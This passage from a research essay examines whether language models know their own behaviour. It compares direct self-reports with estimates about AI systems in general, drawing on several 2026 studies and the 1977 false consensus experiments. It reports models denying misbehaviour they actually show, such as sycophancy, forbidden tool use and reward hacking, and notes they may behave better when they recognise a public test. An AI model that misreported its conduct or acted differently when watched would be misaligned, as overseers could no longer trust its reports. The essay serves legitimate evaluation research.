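"Would you use the forbidden tool?" can be read as a request for a policy, and "I would not" is a reasonable way to state one. Asking how many agents out of 100 would use the tool calls for a frequency estimate instead.

The appendices to *Strangers to Themselves* support this reading. In an experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers to the direct question were exactly zero. Changing only the subject of the final question from "you" to a typical capable AI assistant reduced that share to 49%. With the items in view, the researchers could pair the answers by item. In 27% of the pairs the model gave zero for itself and a higher number for the assistant, and in 3% it did the reverse.

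The same experiment varied the description that came before the question. The usual version is written in the second person ("you answer a question, then the user disagrees"). The alternative tells the same story about "an AI assistant". These are the correlations with measured behaviour when the models had only a description:

| Description | Question about the model | Question about a typical assistant |
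|---|---|---|
| Second person | +0.11 | +0.19 |
| Third person | +0.07 | +0.06 |

The generic question did better only when the description still said "you". Blandfort and Pawar conclude that their third-person description was a worse prompt, because it lowered the generic question's score so much. They may be right, but then the indirect question's advantage, on this evidence, depends on a detail of phrasing unrelated to whom the question is about. With the test items in view, all four versions scored between 0.32 and 0.38, and none was reliably better than another.

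The wording of the generic question mattered less. Asking about a typical assistant in 100 situations gave a correlation of 0.19, and asking about 100 agents in one situation gave 0.18. Critcher and Dunning found a 14-point difference between similar wordings when they asked people, but that was a difference in level, which a correlation does not measure.

With the items in view, answers to the original wordings of the generic and direct questions correlated at only 0.43. If the generic answer were the model's judgement of itself with the flattery removed, both questions should rank the conditions in nearly the same order. Random variation is an unlikely explanation for the low correlation, because models gave much the same answers when the researchers repeated their questions (reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95). Blandfort and Pawar therefore describe the generic question as an equally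 accurate replacement for the direct one, not a corrected version of it.

They also tested whether the gap between the two answers reflected self-knowledge. If it did, an unusually sycophantic model should rate itself higher, relative to AI in general, in the conditions where it gives in more than other models do. In four versions of this test, the correlation between the gap and the model's actual differences from other models ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none differed reliably from zero.

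### Other ways of making an admission easier

Blandfort and Pawar tried several of the masking techniques that survey researchers use. A list experiment took about half of all their prediction calls, and the number of statements models accepted in it had a correlation of 0.00 (interval −0.09 to +0.10) with how much they misbehaved across conditions. This does not contradict Chupilkin, whose list experiments raised the number of statements that models accepted, because he measured whether the count went up, not whether it tracked misbehavior.

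Promising anonymity did not change the models' denials. Randomised response worked for one model on one test, sycophancy, where the correlation reached 0.47. Even there, the information came from how often the model chose the option that revealed nothing, not from franker answers. A prompt that combined slang with an assurance that models do this all the time ended Llama 4 Maverick's denials on PropensityBench, also with a correlation of 0.47. The other models responded to the same prompt with denials or noise.

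Explaining the test more fully made the answers worse. When the prompt stated that the behaviour in question was picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of its own rate fell from 75% to zero.

A forced choice was more useful. The researchers described two situations and asked the model in which it was more likely to take the action. These answers correlated at 0.22 with behaviour, compared with 0.16 for the generic question from the same kind of description, although the forced choice covers only eight of the nine tests. On PropensityBench it reached 0.21, where the ordinary direct question had scored zero. Even when a model denies a behaviour, its choices can apparently still indicate where that behaviour is more likely, without any change of referent. The method gives no rates, so it cannot replace a generic question when a researcher needs a percentage.

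### Thin data and newer models

The direct question sometimes scored higher than the generic one. On agentic misalignment, working from a description, the direct question scored 0.19 and the generic one 0.10. On the airline hand-offs with the items in view, the rank correlation was 0.19 for the direct question and 0.06 for the generic one. On the airline policy test, both scored about zero.

These differences rest on little data. The two airline tests have only seven conditions each, so a model whose answers bore no relation to its behaviour would still produce a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in four. In the tests that involve tools or staged pressure, the model sees only the opening of a long interaction, so a poor prediction may reflect the difficulty of forecasting a conversation rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

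Fifteen of the 108 combinations of model and test dropped out, six because the measured rates were too noisy to use and nine because the model never showed the behaviour being tested, which left nothing to predict. Five of those nine were on agentic misalignment and three on PropensityBench, and most of the nine involved Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5. The evidence on serious misbehaviour therefore comes mainly from models that misbehaved at least some of the time in these tests.

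A rate of zero may itself be misleading, because the tests are public and a model that recognises one may behave better than it would elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar had no way to detect this. If it happened, the direct answers understate ordinary behaviour by more than the table shows.

The study found no reliable difference in self-knowledge between the three larger models and the six smaller ones, but the interval for their direct answers (−0.12 to +0.17) is consistent with the larger models being modestly better. Across the 12 entries, those that did better on the exam questions also tended to describe themselves more accurately, though with so few entries the correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance.

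No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest work is *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), which reports quick experiments on models including Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Without a system prompt, the models could identify their family but not their size or version. Fable and Haiku gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability, and recent models tended to underestimate theirs. Letting the models search the web and test their abilities with code barely changed their estimates, and most of that small change came from working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later model.

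Variengien suggests that models' self-descriptions come more from text about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar explain their results in much the same way. This explanation would also account for the low estimates, since the training data describes systems weaker than the model trained on it.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best-known result on the other side comes from an experiment by Binder and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. This suggests that it had information an outside observer lacked, which researchers call privileged access.

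Blandfort and Pawar repeated that kind of training on four models, and it worked. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting features of its own next reply, such as the second word, rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its description of its general behaviour and the measured rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. A model's ability to predict its reply to a particular prompt appears to be separate from its ability to estimate how often it gives in to users. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this may be because the next reply depends on what the model computes as it reads the prompt, so training can connect an answer to information that is already there, whereas no single computation contains a rate across many situations.

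They also tried training models on records of how often they had behaved in various ways. The models learned to predict these rates, but the training changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Showing a model its record improved its predictions without changing its behaviour. Other models that read the same record predicted just as well (0.25, compared with 0.24 for the model itself).

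Later attempts to find privileged access have mostly failed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other did itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models can tell if an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Training improved this skill in three models, but the way the improvement carried over between models suggested that they had become better at prediction in general, not that they could observe their own workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study by Song and others in which models did no better when asked about their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their replies are) than when asked about other models'.

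Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' self-reports agreed with their behaviour within a single conversation. Across separate conversations, the agreement held only for behaviour that depended on something outside the immediate prompt. Blandfort and Pawar's weak correlations fit this pattern, because they elicited predictions and measured behaviour separately. In Kocielnik's experiments, giving models a persona made their self-reports more stable but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

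In concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025, researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's computation and ask the model whether it notices anything. Models sometimes do, without any training for the task. This is probably the most direct evidence for privileged access, but noticing an injected concept is very different from knowing how often one abandons a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar leave open whether one ability could support the other.

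The evidence from concept injection has also weakened. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. The strongest candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outside researchers cannot inspect.

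## Which human confounds carry over to a language model

An indirect question gives information about respondents only if something about them affects the answer. This is usually a safe assumption for people, although other things affect their answers too. It is doubtful for language models, because they have shown little knowledge of their own behaviour. A confound known from human surveys may therefore be missing in a model, or may be present for a different reason.

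| Confound | Cause in people | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus and projection | Using one's own choice as evidence about others | A choice or habit of its own that affects its estimate |
| Stereotype | Hearsay, news and a limited circle of acquaintances | Text about the group |
| Desirability | Wanting approval, or having a flattering view of oneself | Training that favours flattering descriptions |
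| Pluralistic ignorance | Knowing one's own doubts but seeing only what others do | Private attitudes that it can detect in itself |

### False consensus with assigned choices

In early 2024, Choi and colleagues gave the four stories from the 1977 Stanford study to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played 40 undergraduates, whose descriptions differed only in name, gender and nationality (Korean or American).

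When the researchers first let these students choose, all 40 made the same choice in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story. For the supermarket commercial, for example, all of GPT-4's students would sign the release, and none of Claude's or Mixtral's would. In those 12 cases, the researchers could not compare the estimates of students who agreed with those of students who refused.

They therefore assigned the choices by writing an option into the conversation as if the model had already picked it. They then asked the model what percentage of the student's peers would choose each option. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

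| Option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Students in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write term papers individually | 0.3 | 20.0* | 11.3* | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Sign the release | 8.3* | 25.5* | 1.0* | 40.5* | 18.3 |
| Pay the speeding fine | 2.5* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3* | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 20.0* | 9.1* | 17.8* | 3.3* | 8.9 |

Choi and colleagues concluded that popular models generally show the effect, and usually a weaker one than people do. (They give the last human gap as 17.2, but the 1977 estimates differ by only 8.9. By that figure, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 had about twice the human gap on the space programme.)

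The significance asterisks mean less than they would in a human study. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, and the 40 prompts were nearly identical. On the space programme, all 40 of GPT-4's students gave 60% to whichever option the researchers had assigned. The test counts these as 40 observations, but they are closer to one observation repeated 40 times. The result shows that the gap persists when the name changes, but not that it would appear in a fifth story.

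The gaps also vary much more between stories in models than in people. Mixtral's ranged from 0.9 to 40.5. The speeding ticket story produced the weakest results, with no gap in two models, although it is one of the more dependable stories in people. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) lists it among the effects that researchers reproduced in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. Choi and colleagues suspect that the models predicted most people would pay the ticket, whichever option the models had been assigned, because developers had trained them to avoid anything that looks like defying the law.

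### What an assigned choice can test

Half of GPT-4's supermarket prompts stated that the student had refused to sign, although every one of its students would have signed if left to choose. The model's own inclination therefore could not have produced the gap. The prompts differed in a line recording whether one undergraduate had signed or refused. By Dawes's argument about coloured chips, that line gives any reader some evidence about other undergraduates, whether or not the reader made the choice. The experiment tests whether a model draws inferences from a stated choice, rather than whether it projects its own disposition.

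A second experiment by Choi and colleagues supports this reading. After the assigned choice they inserted a short paragraph, then asked for the estimate as before. The paragraph gave reasons for the assigned option, reasons for the opposite one, or a description of unicorns at an ice cream party. These are the gaps for the supermarket story:

| Inserted paragraph | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
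|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Reasons for the assigned option | 20.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 47.9 |
| Reasons for the other option | −9.5 | −29.5 | −3.3 | −33.0 |
| Unicorns | 19.5 | 27.7 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The reasons were in the first person, so in the third row the conversation recorded a decision to sign followed by an explanation of why "I" had not signed, or the reverse. All four models' estimates followed the explanation, which was the latest and fullest statement in the conversation. For Claude 3 and Mixtral, the reversed gap was nearly as large as the original or larger. A paragraph about unicorns, which had no bearing on supermarkets, raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1 point to 37, so the size of any single gap calls for caution.

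The students' nationality also mattered for two of the models. GPT-4's gap in the supermarket story was 15.5 points for Korean students and 1.0 for American ones, and Claude 3's was 31.0 and 20.0. Choi and Cha found a difference in the same direction among real students in 2019, with gaps of 39.3 points for Koreans and 8.9 for Americans. GPT-4 and Claude 3 may have learned something true about the two populations, which would be knowledge or a stereotype and again not projection. The gaps for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral hardly differed by nationality.

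### When the choice is the model's own

Choi and colleagues checked their result on the four combinations of model and topic in which the students had disagreed when free to choose. The gap was about 20 points for GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 on the space programme, but only 0.3 for Mixtral on term papers and 1.0 for Claude 3 on the speeding ticket. They considered this much the same as their main result, but the support is weak because only two of the four gaps were significant, and one of the others compared 37 students with three.

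Even these choices reflected the invented students more than the model, since GPT-4's vote varied with the student's name. The choice was also still in the conversation when the model made its estimate, so the model could still have been inferring from the text. A cleaner test would ask for the estimate in a new conversation and compare models that choose differently.

The published figures allow a rough version of that comparison, because averaging each model's estimates over the two assigned choices cancels the effect of the assignment. On the supermarket story, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, whose students always signed when free to choose, estimate on average that 63% of peers would sign. Claude 3 and Mixtral, whose students never signed, estimate 52%. On the space programme, the two models whose students mostly voted for the cut estimate 54% support for it, and the other two estimate 46%. Both differences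 are in the direction expected from projection. With four models and two stories, this could easily be chance, and GPT-4 and Mixtral gave nearly identical estimates for the supermarket story although their students made opposite choices.

Even if such a link proved reliable, the causation could run the other way. A model that expects most people to sign may choose to sign because of that expectation. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that models are extremely sensitive to documented human behaviour, so much so that telling a model what people do shifts its own answers. Krueger and Clement worried about this kind of conformity in their students, and the worry is more serious for a system that learned nearly everything from records of what people do and say.

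Later studies have let models choose for themselves, but the results are hard to use. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) had agents state a preference and estimate how many others shared it, then compared the estimates with the actual share among repeated runs of the same model. The estimates were too low in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, which looks like the reverse of the human effect.

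Bose reads this as an artefact, and he is surely right. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee in 95 runs out of 100 and estimates that 65% of others would pick tea. That estimate is 30 points too low for the model's own copies but almost exactly right for a human population in which 66% prefer tea. Bose recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population. This would give a sensible true figure, but the effect could still not be tested as Ross and colleagues defined it, because their definition also needs a group that picks coffee.

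*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments for ten models, including all three questionnaires from the 1977 study, and the models made their own choices. Each experiment's score was the probability that the models' data and the human data support the same conclusion. The average score across false consensus and three other effects in judgement and decision-making ranged from 0.11 to 0.67, depending on the model and on how much background the prompt gave it. A later version with revised scoring, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), reported a range of 0.37 to 0.67. A model with an average near 0.5 could still show a strong false consensus effect, because the models tended either to match a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely.

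The training data for all these models probably included descriptions of the 1977 study. Bose shows how much this can matter, using another famous experiment in which people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B gave the group's wrong answer 46.2% of the time on the textbook task, but 3.8% on a new task with the same structure. Liu and colleagues' results are less concerning, since rewording and disguising their experiments changed the scores by at most 5.2 points. Still, a false consensus test with new stories would be easy to run and much easier to interpret.

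### How much a model should rely on itself

Under the rule for drawing chips, someone who knows how 1,000 other people chose should give their own choice a weight of 1/1,003, which moves the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point. Language models have read accounts of far more than 1,000 people. Few of those accounts will bear on a given question, such as whether students would sign a release, but a model that reasoned well would seldom need to rely on its own case.

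The rule also assumes that the respondent belongs to the population being predicted. A language model doesn't, and its preferences come partly from training by a developer who wanted a polite and cautious assistant. When it predicts people's answers, it therefore has even more reason to set its own preferences aside than the business students who had to predict consumers.

One counterargument is that a model's inclinations come largely from human writing, so an inclination to sign the release summarizes what people write about such requests. Consulting that inclination would be a way of consulting the data. But the model's own position and its view of the group would then have a common source, as beliefs and behaviour do in Vanberg's account of people, so a correlation between them would not show that one influenced the other.

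Asking about "AI systems in general" makes the model a member of the group again. How much weight it should give its own case depends on how alike AI systems are. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar estimated what share of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour across conditions was specific to that model. The share was about 4% on exam questions, where all the models found the same subjects hard, about 10% on reward hacking, and about 97% on the airline's booking rules. A model that knew its own record could reasonably generalise from it to other models on exam questions and reward hacking, but would learn almost nothing about them from its record on the booking rules.

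Models don't seem to know their own record, though, so they may use their description of themselves instead. Suppose a model misbehaves 40% of the time but describes its own rate as zero, and pictures AI systems as misbehaving 50% of the time. With a weight of 0.3 on itself, the formula for a mixed answer gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 50 = 35%, compared with 47% if it had used its real rate. Projection would then let the model's denial lower its estimate for others, whereas users of the technique hope projection will reveal the model's real behaviour.

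The other candidate is the process of working through a test item. A student who finds an exam question hard will expect her classmates to struggle with it, without consulting any view of herself. Blandfort and Pawar's side experiment with named rivals suggests something similar happens in models. This is the closest parallel to human projection in their data, though it comes only from the development conditions.

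"Models like you" narrows the group further. It should justify more weight on the model's own case, but it also makes the question more personal, as "establishments like this one" did for managers with bribes to hide. More basically, a model may not know which models are like it, since Variengien's models could not tell their own size or version without a system prompt. "Other copies of you" would be clearer, and it is the only group for which a weight near 1 is correct. Even then, the answer is informative only if the model can predict itself.

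### The shared picture of AI

A model can answer a question about AI systems without reference to itself, by drawing on the news, fiction, research and company documents that describe them. The answers in *Strangers to Themselves* seem to come from such sources even when the question was about the model. On the discrimination test, different models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another, but only 0.35 with each model's own behaviour. On exam questions the figures were 0.38 and 0.12.

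The models also made similar errors. When they described their own use of forbidden tools, each model's figure was on average 32 points below its real rate. The average of the other models' figures was also 32 points below that rate, so it made almost no difference which model the researchers asked.

Human respondents have stereotypes too, but theirs come from different families, jobs and towns. If 1,000 people estimate how many students drink heavily, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging reduces the random part of the error to about 0.6 points. Only the misconceptions they share remain. When one model is asked 1,000 times, every answer draws on the same training. Suppose the true figure is 50%, what the model has learned implies 30%, and its answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average will settle within a few tenths of a point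 of 30%. The researcher will have a precise estimate of what the model has learned, but it will still be about 20 points below the true figure.

Asking many different models removes little of the error in the level of their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's predictions about itself with the average of what the other models predicted about themselves. When the models could see the test items, using the average reduced the typical error from 23 points to 22 and the tendency to answer too low from 9 points to 8. When they had only a description, it reduced the typical error from 25 points to 23, and the tendency to answer too low stayed at 19. Averaging did improve ordering accuracy, so the models' errors are not identical.

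Liu and colleagues similarly simulated participants by drawing each answer at random from one of ten models. The mixture matched human results less well than single models did, scoring between 0.27 and 0.37, while single models averaged about 0.40. Changing the temperature of one model had no consistent effect. Differences between models, or between runs of one model, are evidently a poor substitute for differences between people.

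Two other studies examine how models represent opinion in human groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup. Rewording the question or drawing more samples would not correct that. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the distribution of opinion that a model states for a group with the distribution implied by the probabilities it assigns to each answer, and measures how often the two differ on which opinion is most common. Researchers may have to choose which distribution to use as the model's estimate of a group's opinions.

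Sampling one model repeatedly can make projection look like knowledge of others. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) treats repeated answers from a model as a population, and scores how much its members agree and how well they predict one another's judgements. Because the members are copies of one model, each could predict the others well by reporting its own judgement, a strategy that would produce false consensus in a human population.

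### Protecting the image of AI systems

Models describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI agents in general, so some form of desirability bias has carried over. It presumably comes from training, since developers reward answers in which the assistant behaves well. That training might also make models describe AI systems in general more favourably. Similarly, businesspeople in Romania who seemed to be hiding their own conduct were also less willing to mention officials who kept part of the fees.

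Models' generic answers do not consistently err in AI's favour, as they should if models were protecting AI systems as a class. Given only a description, models overestimated how often AI agents cheat for points and underestimated how well they do on exams, and both errors make AI systems look worse than they are. On the test of lying under pressure, the generic answers were too low when models had only a description, but 28 points too high once they saw the items. A steady wish to defend AI systems would not explain that reversal.

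The exceptions are the most serious behaviours. Even with the items in view, the generic answers were 19 points too low on forbidden tools and 18 points too low on blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. Models may be reticent about models in general only when the accusation is serious, as Romanian respondents were. But they may also believe the low figures, since most descriptions of AI assistants show them refusing such things, whereas the tests were built to make refusal difficult.

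Three comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same descriptions to people and see whether they also guess too low. They could ask models how often human employees would do the same things in the same situations, and check the answers against experiments with people. They could also ask the generic question of a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant. If a model underestimates misconduct by AI agents much more than misconduct by employees, and its base version does not, the assistant training is the likely cause.

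The gap between "me" and "AI in general" also resembles pluralistic ignorance, but nothing in the evidence on self-knowledge suggests that models have private misgivings to compare with others' conduct, as students at a party do. Models also don't reliably imitate the human pattern. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses* includes the Princeton drinking study and gives pluralistic ignorance as an example of an effect whose direction and size differ between simulated participants and people.

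### Training copies of one model

Researchers cannot cleanly separate projection from stereotypes in surveys of people. Students who would wear the sandwich board also differ from those who would not in their friends and experience, and researchers cannot make two copies of one student with the same memories and change a habit in only one of them.

Researchers can come close to isolating how a language model's own behaviour affects its answers to indirect questions. They would train two copies of the model to behave differently in one respect, measure how each behaves, and ask both the same question about AI systems in general. Since the copies have read the same text about AI systems, they should have the same beliefs about the group, and any difference between their answers should come from the difference in behaviour.

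Suppose one copy gives in to a mistaken user 20% of the time and the other 60%. Asked how often AI systems in general give in, the first answers 45% and the second 49%. The weight on the model's own behaviour is the difference in answers divided by the difference in behaviour:

*w = (49 − 45) / (60 − 20) = 0.1*

The shared picture of the group, *G*, can be calculated from either copy's answer. For the first copy, 45 = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × *G*, which gives *G* = 47.8, and the second copy's figures give the same value. The second copy is needed because a single indirect answer gives only one equation.

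If the weight were 0.1, the generic question would be a poor way to learn about a particular model. A threefold difference in behaviour would move the answer by 4 points, and a small change in wording could easily hide that. The test could still detect the difference because both copies would get the same wording, but a researcher with one untrained model could not.

Asking each copy about itself as well would show why the generic answers moved or failed to move. These invented results all come from copies that give in 20% and 60% of the time:

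| Direct answers | Generic answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60% | 45%, 49% | The copies know their habits and project them slightly |
| 20%, 60% | 47%, 47% | They know their habits but do not project them |
| 5%, 5% | 47%, 47% | The habit affects neither answer |
| 0%, 0% | 30%, 50% | They deny the habit, but it affects what they say about others |

Advocates of indirect questioning hope for the result in the last row. It would mean that the generic question, with a weight of 0.5, brought out something the direct question did not.

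Existing work covers part of this experiment. "Tell me about yourself: LLMs are aware of their learned behaviors" (Betley et al., 2025) concerns the direct column. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models' tendency to say yes regardless of the question shifted, by about 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 in Gemma-4-31B. They asked the trained copies about themselves, not about AI systems in general. Adding the generic question for copies like these would take little extra work, though the small changes in Gemma would make any weight hard to measure.

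The weak point is the assumption that training doesn't change the model's picture of AI assistants in general. Examples of an AI assistant giving in to users may teach the model that AI assistants give in, which would raise its generic answer without any projection. A third copy, given descriptions of other assistants that give in while its own behaviour stays the same, could serve as a control. If its generic answer rises as much as that of the copy trained to give in, the rise came from the text rather than from projection.

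Researchers would also need more than two levels of behaviour. If copies that give in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time produce generic answers that rise in even steps, chance is an unlikely explanation. Questions on unrelated habits would show whether the training had changed the copies more broadly. Repeating the question about different groups would test the argument about membership. A model that reasons as Dawes recommends should have a weight near zero for "most people", a larger one for "AI systems in general", and the largest for "other copies of you".
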